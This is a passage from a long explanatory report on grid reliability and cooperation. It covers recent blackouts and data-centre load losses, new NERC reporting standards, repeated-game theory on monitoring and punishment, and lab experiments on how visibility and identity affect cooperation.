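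Better data would have been most useful during the morning. If operators had known that several plants were not delivering their reactive power, they could have brought other plants online or connected more reactors. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In the last minute, even perfect data would probably have changed little without automatic equipment to act on it. The existing automatic defences were designed for a shortage of generation, so they disconnected customers, which tends to raise voltage further.

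The blackout looks more like a failure of rules and speed than of visibility. The shortfall in reactive power is the part most relevant to cooperation between controllers. Some plants did not meet a shared obligation, and the data needed to notice this was largely obtainable, but the rules set no penalty for falling short, which real-time monitoring would not have changed.

### Data centres in Northern Virginia

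Most of the units the Iberian operators could not see were small, but the customers that surprised the operator in Northern Virginia were among the largest on the grid.

Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly when the grid voltage dips. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, battery systems usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, often in well under a second. Rotary systems use a flywheel to carry the load until a diesel engine starts, and typically someone has to switch the load back by hand. Many sites also count voltage dips and, after a set number (typically three within a minute), move to backup power until staff reconnect them to the grid (NERC, 2025).

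On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line. Faults on overhead lines are often temporary, so utilities install controls that automatically re-energise a line after it trips. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip. The controls were set for three attempts, staggered between the line's two ends, which produced six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. At the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, roughly 1,260 MW of data-centre load left the grid and did not return for hours. The total load reduction was about 1,500 MW.

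The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of these customers, and its protection had cleared every fault correctly. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the dip counters. Each was reasonable on its own. Repeated reclosing restores supply quickly after a temporary fault, and switching to backup after several dips keeps a site from wearing out its batteries on a bad supply.

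The operator could know each large site's location and power use, but not what the site would do after a third dip. A dip counter does not show up in ordinary telemetry until it reaches its limit, so years of readings from a site would not have revealed it. In gridworld terms, the operator could observe the other agents' actions but not their policies, and the policies mattered only in a situation that had rarely occurred.

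### A larger loss two years later

About 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid in a similar event on 17 February 2025. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line in the area served by Dominion, Virginia's main utility. Total load at PJM, which operates the largest US grid, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This drop of about 3.8 GW was the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

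*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account alongside Dominion's preliminary findings. The line first opened at 07:56:09. Its controls failed to re-energise it immediately, and failed again from each end at 07:56:25 and 07:56:30. At 07:56:33 Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW. Four faults in 21 seconds would be enough to trigger a counter set to three voltage dips, but the preliminary findings attribute the loss to how data centres respond to abnormal voltage and do not identify a counter as the cause.

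The second wave had a different trigger. With so much load gone, the voltage rose, and at 07:57:40 another 1,099 MW of data centres moved to backup power in response. These sites were reacting to the effect of other data centres leaving, much as the Spanish plants had reacted to one another through the voltage they shared. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the net drop. Dominion's own estimate for its zone is 3,869 MW, or 22% of the load there.)

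Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow thirty, and customers returned their load within half an hour. The operators coped once they could see what had happened. Outsiders could see part of it too. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Reuters report from the same day, describes how the head of Ting Labs located the centre of the disturbance in northern Virginia using the company's network of 1.4 million sensors. The voltage measurements did not show why the load had disconnected, and the cause was still publicly unknown.

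Dominion's head of system operations said that the load transferred "without warning". The transfer itself was sudden, but NERC had warned of the risk after the 2024 event. It had advised operators to require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, study how much load a fault could remove, and account for such loads when configuring automatic reclosing. In a presentation in Texas, NERC (2025) said that work was still needed to understand how every facility would respond. By July 2026 the mechanism was well known, but operators still knew the settings at individual sites only if the owners chose to disclose them.

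Incentives explain much of the rest. Savalia (2026) argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that moving to batteries costs a data centre next to nothing, whereas a rack of servers losing power is very costly. Each site therefore benefits from disconnecting early, but the grid suffers when many do so together. No mandatory reliability standard required data centres to stay connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that they were disconnecting too early for a fault that the grid had cleared normally. Incentives and outdated rules contributed more to the 2026 loss than poor visibility, which was largely responsible for the 2024 loss.

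### What data centres will have to report

Regulators had started work on rules before the July 2026 event. In May, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, with seven essential actions on matters including modelling, instruments and protection. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes that it was the third such alert in NERC's history. The alert applied to companies already registered with NERC, which did not include data centres as such.

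FERC issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* on 16 July 2026, six days before the 3.8 GW loss. The order directs NERC to file a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December 2026. It also calls for changes to NERC's registration rules, and for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order itself does not specify any telemetry.

The data duties are in three new standards that NERC put out for comment until 18 September, as announced in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). They cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more and mainly house computing equipment, whether for AI, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary online services. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the August drafts, and the details may have changed before the final vote:

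- **CLO-001, models and settings.** Owners give grid planners the settings and capabilities that determine when a site trips, what disturbances it can ride through (stay connected during) and how it recovers. They also report how much of the load is computing equipment and its expected uses or behaviour. They update the data at least every 13 months and after certain changes, and document that the model matches the equipment in service.
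- **CLO-002, operating data.** As under TOP-003 and IRO-010, grid operators specify the data they need, and data centres must supply it. Data centres must also follow operating instructions and maintain a working voice link with the operator.
- **CLO-003, recorders.** Owners log the operation of their circuit breakers. Whoever owns the main transformer records faults and slower disturbances on all three phases at the grid connection. The recordings carry synchronized times, and the owner supplies them on request.

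Of these, CLO-001 addresses the blind spot of 2024 most directly, because it gives planners a site's trip settings before a fault occurs. CLO-002 would show an operator more of what a site is doing at a given moment. The recorders would mainly help investigators after an event, and would have helped the Iberian panel.

The first set of standards does not require a data centre to ride through any particular disturbance. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Until then, operators could learn that a site will disconnect after three dips but could not make it stay connected. Knowing the settings would still let them reduce the number of automatic reclosing attempts near data centres, or plan for the combined loss as they would for the failure of a large power station. The size threshold leaves a gap similar to the one for rooftop solar, since twenty separate 40 MW sites would total 800 MW without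 any having to register.

The standards went to a ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in mid-October that the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability Concerns* (Patel, 2026).

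### The 2003 blackout

Poor visibility played a much larger part in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) groups the 2003 blackout with failures in which transmission lines trip one after another, a more familiar pattern than the voltage cascade in Spain.

A joint US-Canadian task force traced the start of the August 2003 blackout to Ohio. Alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., and its operators did not notice. Within an hour and a half, three of its major lines had sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, MISO, was also supposed to monitor the system, but its state estimator could not produce a usable result for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked the status of a line in the area of PJM, a neighbouring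 coordinator. Operators at American Electric Power, a utility in PJM's area, noticed a shared line trip and phoned FirstEnergy, whose staff had seen no alarm. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for handling a problem near their common border.

Most of the necessary readings existed somewhere that afternoon, but no one had put them together. The overgrown trees were a maintenance failure that a better display would not have fixed. Still, the operators had far more time than those in Spain, because almost two hours passed between the alarm failure and the start of the uncontrollable cascade. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade began could have prevented the blackout.

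## What does game theory predict when rivals can monitor each other better?

Before the 2025 blackout, several Spanish generators fell short of a shared obligation and faced neither live monitoring nor a penalty. Repeated-game theory, the branch of economics that studies parties who deal with each other repeatedly, treats monitoring and penalties as one problem, because a threat deters a lapse only if the lapse changes what others observe and those observations change what they do next. Economists developed most of the theory for cartels, where restraint means keeping prices high at customers' expense. The same mathematics applies when restraint is welcome, as when two batteries avoid pushing a shared line to its voltage limit.

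When a social dilemma is repeated, a party that lapses in one round can lose payoffs in later ones. The theory multiplies a payoff by a discount factor δ for each round of delay, which works like the learning agents' γ. For example, if the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.9 even for a party that doesn't mind waiting. The parties show restraint when the immediate gain from a lapse is smaller than the discounted loss that follows.

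Game theory mostly describes what behavior parties could sustain, and is much weaker at predicting what they will do. It looks for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Permanent defection by everyone is nearly always an equilibrium. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a common complaint that the standard approach typically cannot rule out any combination of actions.

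### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Under perfect monitoring, every party learns exactly what every other party did in each round. Two gridworld agents that can see each other come close to this. Under imperfect public monitoring, all parties receive the same signal, which depends on their actions and also on chance. Grid frequency is a fair example. Under private monitoring, each party receives its own signal and does not know what the others received. An example is a battery that infers its neighbour's behaviour from the voltage at its own terminals.

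More information can therefore mean two things: a more accurate signal, or a signal that more parties know they share.

### A shared alarm

Suppose two controllers draw on one resource. Each earns 3 per round if both restrain themselves, and 1 if both over-use. If only one over-uses, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. These figures are averages. Actual earnings vary with weather, demand and other chance factors, so a controller can't tell from one round's earnings what the other did.

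Both controllers receive a public alarm, which sounds with probability $q$ in a round when either over-uses and with probability $f$ when neither does. Both restrain themselves until the first alarm and over-use forever afterwards. The threat to over-use forever is credible because, once the other controller is over-using, restraint earns 0 and over-use earns 1.

Let $V$ be the average payoff per round under this arrangement, with later rounds discounted. This round brings 3. After it, restraint continues with probability $1-f$, and otherwise each controller earns 1 forever:

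$$V = 3(1-\delta) + \delta\left[(1-f)V + f\right], \quad\text{so}\quad V = 1 + \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-\delta(1-f)}.$$

A controller that over-uses once gets 5 now and faces an alarm with probability $q$ instead of $f$. It gains 2 in this round and puts $V-1$, the value of restraint over mutual over-use, at greater risk. Restraint holds if

$$2(1-\delta) \le \delta(q-f)(V-1).$$

Substituting for $V$ and simplifying gives

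$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q-2f}.$$

It is enough to check a single lapse, because if no single lapse pays, no longer plan of lapses pays either.

| Chance of alarm after over-use, $q$ | Chance of false alarm, $f$ | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Impossible |

An alarm that misses 80% of offences can still work if it never sounds by mistake. Adding a 10% false-alarm rate to the same alarm makes restraint impossible, however patient the controllers are. The threshold counts $f$ twice because false alarms do two kinds of damage: they shrink the difference that a lapse makes to the chance of punishment, and they shorten the period of restraint that a lapse would put at risk. With these payoffs, over-use has to make an alarm more than twice as likely. (The multiple is one plus the gain from a lapse divided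 by the gain from mutual restraint, and here both gains are 2.)

Gridworld agents often miss defections but rarely detect ones that didn't happen, which puts them near the second row. Controllers that rely on meters miss defections and also get some false alarms. A gridworld experiment in which a weak signal sustains cooperation is therefore a poor guide to how an equally weak but noisy signal would affect cooperation on a power grid.

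False alarms lower payoffs even when restraint remains possible. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff is 2.05 with $f = 0.1$ and 2.83 with $f = 0.01$, provided the alarm also catches enough real over-use ($q$ of at least 0.31 and 0.13 respectively). Restraint lasts ten rounds on average with $f = 0.1$ and a hundred with $f = 0.01$.

### Punishment when nobody cheated

Firms do not need to end restraint forever to deter cheating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled cartels that face uncertain demand. Firms see only the market price, not one another's output, and the price can fall because a rival secretly sold more or because customers wanted less. Firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below that level, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed number of periods, then return to restraint.

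The same change helps the two controllers. With $q = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$ and δ = 0.9, deterring over-use takes at least two rounds of punishment. With two rounds, the average payoff is 2.71, up from 2.05 under permanent punishment.

In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a chance fall in price. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, cartel members would have no reason to hold back. If two controllers on a grid settled into a similar pattern, an investigator who found a period of mutual over-use in the logs couldn't conclude that either had defected first.

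### When a better signal helps

Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that better public information widens the range of outcomes that parties can sustain. "Better" here has a strict definition from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

The alarm example shows why this should be true. Suppose the controllers have the alarm with $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and agree to ignore half its soundings, chosen by a shared random draw. This is in effect a worse alarm, with $q = 0.45$ and $f = 0.05$, so they can sustain anything they could have sustained with the worse alarm. In this case they would also benefit from doing so, since at δ = 0.9 ignoring half the alarms raises the average payoff from 2.05 to 2.38.

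The argument requires everyone to receive the same signal and to base future behaviour only on public information. The version in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) also requires that the parties can observe underlying conditions such as costs and demand.

Kandori's theorem gives a direction but no amounts. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, supply a limit that holds for public and private signals alike:

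$$\text{gain from deviating} \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times \text{detectability} \times \text{payoff variance}}.$$

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the possible signals. For a simple alarm that sounds with probability $q$ after a deviation and $f$ otherwise, it equals $(q-f)^2/\left(f(1-f)\right)$. With $f = 0.1$, detectability is about 7.1 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.11 for $q = 0.2$, a 64-fold difference. Offsetting that difference through patience alone would require raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to about 0.998. The payoff variance must be positive because incentives require some outcomes to be better than others. The limit is a necessary condition, so a case that satisfies it may still fail for other reasons.

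Cooperation also depends on the number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated games with many players* shows that when each player's actions carry independent noise, cooperation is impossible if the monitoring system can carry too little information per player relative to the discount rate. Thousands of batteries that could monitor only one shared quantity, such as frequency, would probably be unable to cooperate, since each has so little effect on it.

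### Faster is not always better

Under perfect monitoring, quicker news of a lapse, from phasor measurements instead of SCADA polls for example, makes cooperation easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before information arrives. Under imperfect monitoring the three have different effects, and delaying information can make cooperation easier.

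The case that came out as impossible, $q = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, remains impossible even if the controllers are very patient, with δ = 0.996. Over-using once still gains 2 and raises the chance of an alarm by ten percentage points. But false alarms would end restraint after about ten rounds anyway, so the future at risk is worth only about 19. The expected loss is therefore about 1.9, which is less than the gain from over-using.

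Now suppose that the alarm record comes out only after every second round, and that the controllers end restraint only if the alarm sounded in both rounds. False alarms then end restraint in 1% of two-round blocks, and the future is worth about 220. A single over-use raises the chance of a double alarm from 1% to 2%, an expected loss of about 2.2. Restraint now holds, with an average payoff of 1.89 instead of 1, even though the alarm is as noisy as before. If the controllers saw each alarm at once, the scheme would collapse, because after a first round with no alarm both would know that nothing could trigger punishment in that block, and both would over-use in the second.

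It also matters whether the signals are good or bad news. Pearce and colleagues studied signals that arrive as separate events at random times. If the events are bad news, meaning they are more frequent when someone defects, parties who act very often can still sustain some cooperation by punishing when one arrives. An unexpected breaker trip on a grid would be an example. If the events are good news, parties have to punish when none arrives. Over a very short interval a good event is unlikely whatever anyone does, so its absence reveals almost nothing, and cooperation fails.

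In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that sell the same product and compete in quantities. They proved that collusion becomes impossible as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden jumps, and depends only on total output. This holds even if the firms take turns or pay each other compensation. In one of their examples, collusion fails even though anyone who looks at the price can tell at once whether the firms are colluding.

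If colluding firms act 100 times as often, cheating once gains a firm only a hundredth as much, so a hundredth of the extra chance of punishment is enough to deter it. But each decision is then based on much noisier data. In the model, the probability of a false alarm per decision can fall by only about a factor of ten, so false alarms per hour rise roughly tenfold or more. In the limit, as firms act ever more often, the losses from price wars cancel all the gains from collusion.

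Firms that see data as it arrives can't commit to judging it only once a day. A firm that sees good prices in the morning knows that punishment has become unlikely, so it sells more in the afternoon. Its rival expects this and sells more from the start. With a fixed interval between decisions, very patient firms can get close to full collusion. The most profitable interval is of intermediate length.

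The cartel of companies producing lysine, an animal-feed ingredient, first tried to police itself through a target price, which failed because members could not tell from a low price who had oversold. It then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and required companies that had sold too much to buy from those that had sold too little. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out, this replaced a continuous signal about total output with a slow one about each company's output.

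Grid frequency resembles the lysine price in that it moves continuously apart from sudden events, reflects only totals, and allows a very fast response. The duopoly model does not describe a grid, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend its result to partners whose joint output depends on the sum of their efforts, which is closer. If the owners of different batteries had to police one another through frequency alone, sampling it faster would be unlikely to help and might hurt. Readings of each battery's output would help more, even at hourly intervals.

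### Separate readings

Private monitoring is harder still, which *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes to the players' lack of common information.

Suppose battery A expects battery B to restrain itself, but A's own meter then suggests that B over-used. If A believes that B is following the arrangement, it must conclude that the reading was noise. Punishing B would start a conflict that B had no reason to expect, since it saw nothing wrong, so A does better to ignore the reading. But B can work this out too, and can then over-use without being punished. A public alarm avoids this problem because both controllers know that it sounded and that the other knows it.

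Theorists have found ways around this, but most require the parties to be exactly indifferent between punishing and forgiving, so that they are willing to let their private readings decide. Maintaining that indifference requires tuning the strategies to δ. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore looked for equilibria that each work for every sufficiently high δ. With perfect monitoring, such equilibria support a wide range of outcomes. With private signals whose errors are independent, they support only permanent defection in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The public alarm scheme above also works for every δ above its threshold, so the controllers don't need to know the exact value.

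Errors on a real network are not fully independent, because a factory switching off moves the voltage at both batteries. Still, the result suggests that two accurate private meters may support less cooperation than one mediocre reading that an operator sends to both parties. If parties with private meters exchange messages, they can sometimes cooperate as much as they would with a shared reading.

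### Information as a guide to cheating

More information also helps a party choose when and where to defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2018 paper on cartels separates three effects of information. Information makes deviations easier to detect and helps a cartel adapt its prices to conditions, which both favour transparency, but it also helps individual firms adapt their cheating to conditions, which favours secrecy.

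Their main theorem concerns cartels that divide up the market, with each firm staying out of the others' home territory. Each firm notices immediately when a rival enters its home market, and it doesn't need to know about distant markets to price well at home. More data on rivals' prices and sales therefore doesn't help firms detect entry or plan, but it does show them which foreign markets would be most profitable to enter. Under these conditions, firms need more patience to sustain the arrangement when they observe one another more precisely.

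One of their examples has ten firms and ten markets, with demand either high or low in each. If demand stays the same from one period to the next 90% of the time, then by their formulas the most a firm can gain from cheating in one period is about 10.4 when firms see only total industry sales, and about 12.7 when they see everyone's prices and sales. The punishment is equally severe in both cases, so the extra data makes cheating more tempting.

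Some real cartels hid members' individual sales from one another, which is consistent with this prediction. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator, and each secretly entered its own sales so that only the total was visible. The plasterboard cartel and two others gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were already illegal, so a wish to comply with antitrust law doesn't explain the secrecy well. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the historical evidence suggestive, and the statistical link they find between market division and coarse data is weak.

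*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, gives more direct support. It describes a detected bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from its designated losers when it was worried about defection. A member who wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and risked losing the auction anyway.

Software can continuously control what information rivals receive. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a shared pricing algorithm that has information about current demand that its client firms lack. The firms are most tempted to undercut one another when demand is high. In the basic model, the most profitable policy is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise to reveal only that it is above the cutoff. Firms then can't distinguish high demand from exceptionally high demand, so they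 have less reason to undercut one another when it is exceptionally high. Collusive prices are higher at every level of demand than under full disclosure.

How far this applies to infrastructure depends on whether defections are already easy to detect. If an operator meters every plant, finer data about rivals may mainly help each plant choose the most profitable time to lapse. The usual case for transparency is much stronger when a plant's lapse is hard to distinguish from noise, as with small units represented by an aggregate model, because detection is then the main obstacle to cooperation.

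### What learning controllers change

All of these results assume that the parties understand the game, know roughly how reliable the signals are, and already play strategies that are best responses to one another. A controller trained by reinforcement learning starts with none of this. It may never find a punishment strategy, even if one exists that would benefit everyone. Some agents cannot represent such a strategy. The alarm scheme needs one bit of memory to record whether the alarm has ever sounded, and the agents in the original 2017 gridworlds had no memory.

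Learning controllers can also be much less patient than firms. A firm's discount factor reflects interest rates, so over a few seconds it is practically 1. An engineer chooses a learning controller's discount factor, often 0.99 per step. If a step lasts four seconds, a penalty one hour away counts for $0.99^{900}$, or about 0.01% of its full weight. However good the telemetry, a fine that arrives with the monthly bill has no direct influence on such a controller unless the designer builds it into the reward at the moment of the offence. The controller's rivals probably don't know its discount factor, and that kind of ignorance undoes cooperation in Cavounidis and colleagues' private-signal case.

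Learning also adds noise, because many algorithms explore by trying random actions. If each of the two controllers over-uses by accident in 5% of rounds, the alarm with $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ sounds in almost 18% of rounds instead of 10%. Exploration usually declines over time, so a pair that fails to cooperate early in training might manage it later, if the controllers haven't already learned that restraint brings no benefit.

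Some departures from the theory favour cooperation. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model fail to cooperate because they can't commit to not reacting to each new piece of data. An engineer can give a controller a fixed policy that reads the record once an hour, so it can't react to new data between readings. Several economists have studied the value of this kind of commitment in pricing algorithms, and others have found that independent algorithms can learn to hold prices above competitive levels with no agreement between their owners. The advantage lasts only while the policy stays fixed. A controller that keeps learning in service can discover the profitable reaction that its designers left out, and an owner can always replace the policy.

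## Do agents cooperate more when they see further and know who is who?

Repeated-game theory gives reasons why seeing more could either help or hurt cooperation. Several experiments have tested this by changing what players see while leaving the rest of the game mostly unchanged. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a wide view hurt cooperation early on but protected it later. Showing names helped cooperation in one game but hurt it in another.

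### A small window on a shared stock

Janssen (2013), in *The role of information in governing the commons*, paid students at Arizona State University to play a game much like Harvest. Groups of five collected tokens worth two cents each from a grid of 29 × 29 cells, in rounds of four minutes. The grid started each round with 210 tokens. Every second, an empty cell could grow a new token with probability

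$$0.01 \times \frac{n}{8},$$

where $n$ is the number of neighbouring cells that hold a token. At that rate, a cell with eight full neighbours takes 100 seconds on average, and a cell with one takes 800, more than three times the length of a round. A group that clears the grid straight away gets 210 tokens and then waits for the clock to run out. A group that harvests as well as possible gets about 665.

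Some groups saw the whole grid. In the others, each player saw only a circle with a radius of six cells around their avatar, about 13% of the grid, and the rest was black. The top of the screen listed how many tokens each player had collected, but players with limited sight could see another player's total only while that player was inside their circle. The treatment therefore simultaneously removed information about the stock, other players' actions and their records.

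In the first round, groups with limited sight depleted the grid more slowly, as Janssen had predicted, and collected more tokens. Most people in such games are conditional cooperators, who hold back as long as they expect others to do the same. If they can see the whole grid, they soon notice that someone is grabbing tokens, and they speed up. With limited sight they notice later, so the stock has more time to grow.

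Groups with limited sight soon lost their advantage. In rounds without chat, their harvest fell by about 30 tokens per round. With full sight, it fell by about six, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Janssen's regression, among groups that had never chatted, those with limited sight harvested about 12 more tokens than those with full sight in the first round, but about 11 fewer in the second and 35 fewer in the third.

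One likely reason is that conditional cooperators who can't see others holding back have little reason to keep believing that they are. The small window also meant that a player who saw no other avatar knew nobody was watching. Unobserved players were more willing to take tokens with few neighbours, even though a bare area needs those tokens to recover. This was clearest in rounds with chat, when most groups had agreed to leave single tokens alone.

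Janssen, Tyson and Lee note in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (2014) that chat usually raises cooperation in games of this kind, and it did in both versions here. But each additional round of chat raised the harvest by about 52 tokens when players saw everything, and by only 20 when they did not. Janssen read all the messages and found that players in both versions made similar rules, such as sparing single tokens, dividing the grid into four corners and a middle, and taking whatever was left in the last 30 seconds. Players with limited sight followed the rules less. A few groups partly solved this by gathering in the middle of the screen at the start of a round, where everyone could check that the others were waiting for the tokens to grow.

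The evidence for the first-round effect is weak. Only eleven groups started without chat, six with limited sight and five with full sight. The p-value is 0.08, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Janssen uses a significance threshold of 10% rather than the usual 5%, though the prediction was made before the data came in, which helps a little. The evidence for the later decline is much stronger (p below 0.001), but it comes from the same small sample. (Janssen reports 115 people in 23 groups, but the breakdown by treatment and the regression both add up to 22 groups.) So it is fairly well established that limited sight weakened cooperation over time, but only plausible that it helped at the start.

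### Upstream and downstream

Janssen's players all had windows of the same size, but on an irrigation canal a user's position determines how much they can find out. *Irrigation experiments in the lab* (Baggio, Rollins and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with five players, A to E, placed in order from the head of the canal to its tail. Each round, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to invest in the canal. The total invested determines the water supply. With normal rainfall, 26 to 30 tokens produce 60 units of water, and ten or fewer produce none. Player A then takes as much water as it likes, followed by B, and so on down to E.

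Each player knows the total supply and how much is left when their turn comes. B can therefore work out exactly what A took, while E can work out only what the other four took together, like a grid operator with one meter for several plants. A decides before anyone else has taken anything. Downstream players mainly respond to a greedy A by investing less in the next round, which hurts them as well as A. Baggio and colleagues found that the behaviour of upstream players was by far the most important influence on how well a group did.

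In an irrigation game of this type, groups whose members knew less about one another's actions maintained the canal and managed the water about as well, on average, as groups whose members knew more. But their investments and shares of the water were less equal, and less equal groups tended to cope worse with disturbances. Someone evaluating only average output would have concluded that the information did not matter.

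It is not entirely clear that sight alone made the difference. The description of *Effect of communication in irrigation games 1.2.0*, a computer model built to explain a set of five-person, ten-round irrigation experiments, also reports more inequality in the restricted treatment, but it labels the two treatments "limited" and "full" communication. If these are the same sessions, players in the two treatments may have differed in what they could tell one another as well as in what they could see.

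Information also has to reach someone who can use it. Shah, Anwar and Ringler (2015) ran a water-distribution game in Punjab for *What role can information play in improved equity in Pakistan's irrigation system?* In the game, information about flows let players act more effectively against overuse, which is a narrower result than showing that water was distributed more fairly.

### Names and records in Clean Up

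The Clean Up experiment by Hughes and colleagues tested whether people clean more when they can tell one another apart. It had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a distinct colour, and on-screen bars showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players were all lavender, and each person saw only their own bar. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same experiment four years earlier.

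The researchers also trained 120 learning agents for each condition. These agents received a reward for apples and a penalty that depended on how their cleaning compared with the group's:

$$r = r_e - \alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0).$$

Here $r_e$ is the ordinary reward from the game, $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own recent cleaning, and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. The weight $\alpha$ is between 2.4 and 3.0, and $\beta$ is between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent that cleans less than average is penalized about 15 times as much as one that exceeds the average by the same amount. Each step of cleaning adds one to the agent's tally, which shrinks by 3% per step, so half of it is gone after 23 steps. The second and third terms are never positive, so an agent still has to eat apples to earn any reward.

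| | Identifiable | Anonymous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: cleaning steps per group | 396 | 337 | −15% |
| People: points per group | 1,227 | 982 | −20% |
| Agents: cleaning steps per group | 422 | 299 | −29% |
| Agents: points per group | 604 | 339 | −44% |

(The rows for people and agents aren't comparable in level, because the two versions of the game had different episode lengths and growth rates.)

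Anonymity moderately reduced cooperation among people. Anonymous groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80% as much. The difference is statistically very clear, but Hughes and colleagues' statement that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong for people.

Both people and agents organised the work by taking turns in the river. The researchers scored each episode from 0, if one player made every trip, to 1, if all five rotated. Scores were higher in the identifiable condition, and groups with higher scores earned more. Players could also have divided the river into territories, but they overlapped more in the identifiable condition than in the anonymous one. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard, pollution will soon build up and apples will become scarce, so seeing someone leave the river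 is a reliable cue to go there. Agents moving at random early in training will see this sequence many times, but five of them will almost never happen to stay in separate territories.

That cue doesn't require names, since a lavender avatar leaving the river is just as visible as a green one. But without colours or bars, a player can't tell whose turn is next. This may be why anonymous groups rotated less, though the experiment did not test it.

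### Two objections to the Clean Up result

The identifiable condition changed both colours and contribution bars, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing who someone is from the effect of knowing what they have done. The bars probably mattered a good deal. In a later questionnaire, 94% of participants said they paid attention to the five-bar display, compared with about a third for the single bar. The bars also showed people's contributions even when those people were out of sight.

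Participants also knew that the others could see their bar. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. The conditions therefore differed in at least three ways: whether players knew who was who, whether they knew how much each had contributed, and whether others could see their own contribution. On a power grid, one of these can be present without the others. In Spain before the 2025 blackout, the operator knew which generators were which, but had no live display of how far each fell short of its obligation.

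The second objection is that some drop in cleaning was close to guaranteed, because the agents' reward included a penalty for cleaning less than the group, and the anonymous condition added noise to the contribution data used to calculate that penalty. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all, and that earlier agents that do would probably be unaffected by anonymity, since their motives don't depend on identity. They also had to tell the agents that cleaning was what counted, and they suggest that agents might instead learn such a norm from public sanctions.

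The designers' best reply is that at the end of training the penalty was small compared with the reward from apples, so agents were not cleaning just to avoid it. The penalty seems to have encouraged them to clean early on, after which the group's behaviour made cleaning worthwhile. The turn-taking result is also harder to attribute to the design, because the formula contains nothing about turns. McKee and colleagues presented it as a model prediction that the human data then confirmed, while the 2025 version more cautiously describes it as a pattern in the human data that the model reproduces.

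Even so, the agents show that a group can use identity and records to cooperate if its members already care about their standing. A controller without this concern might not start cooperating when given the same data.

### When a name helps the exploiter

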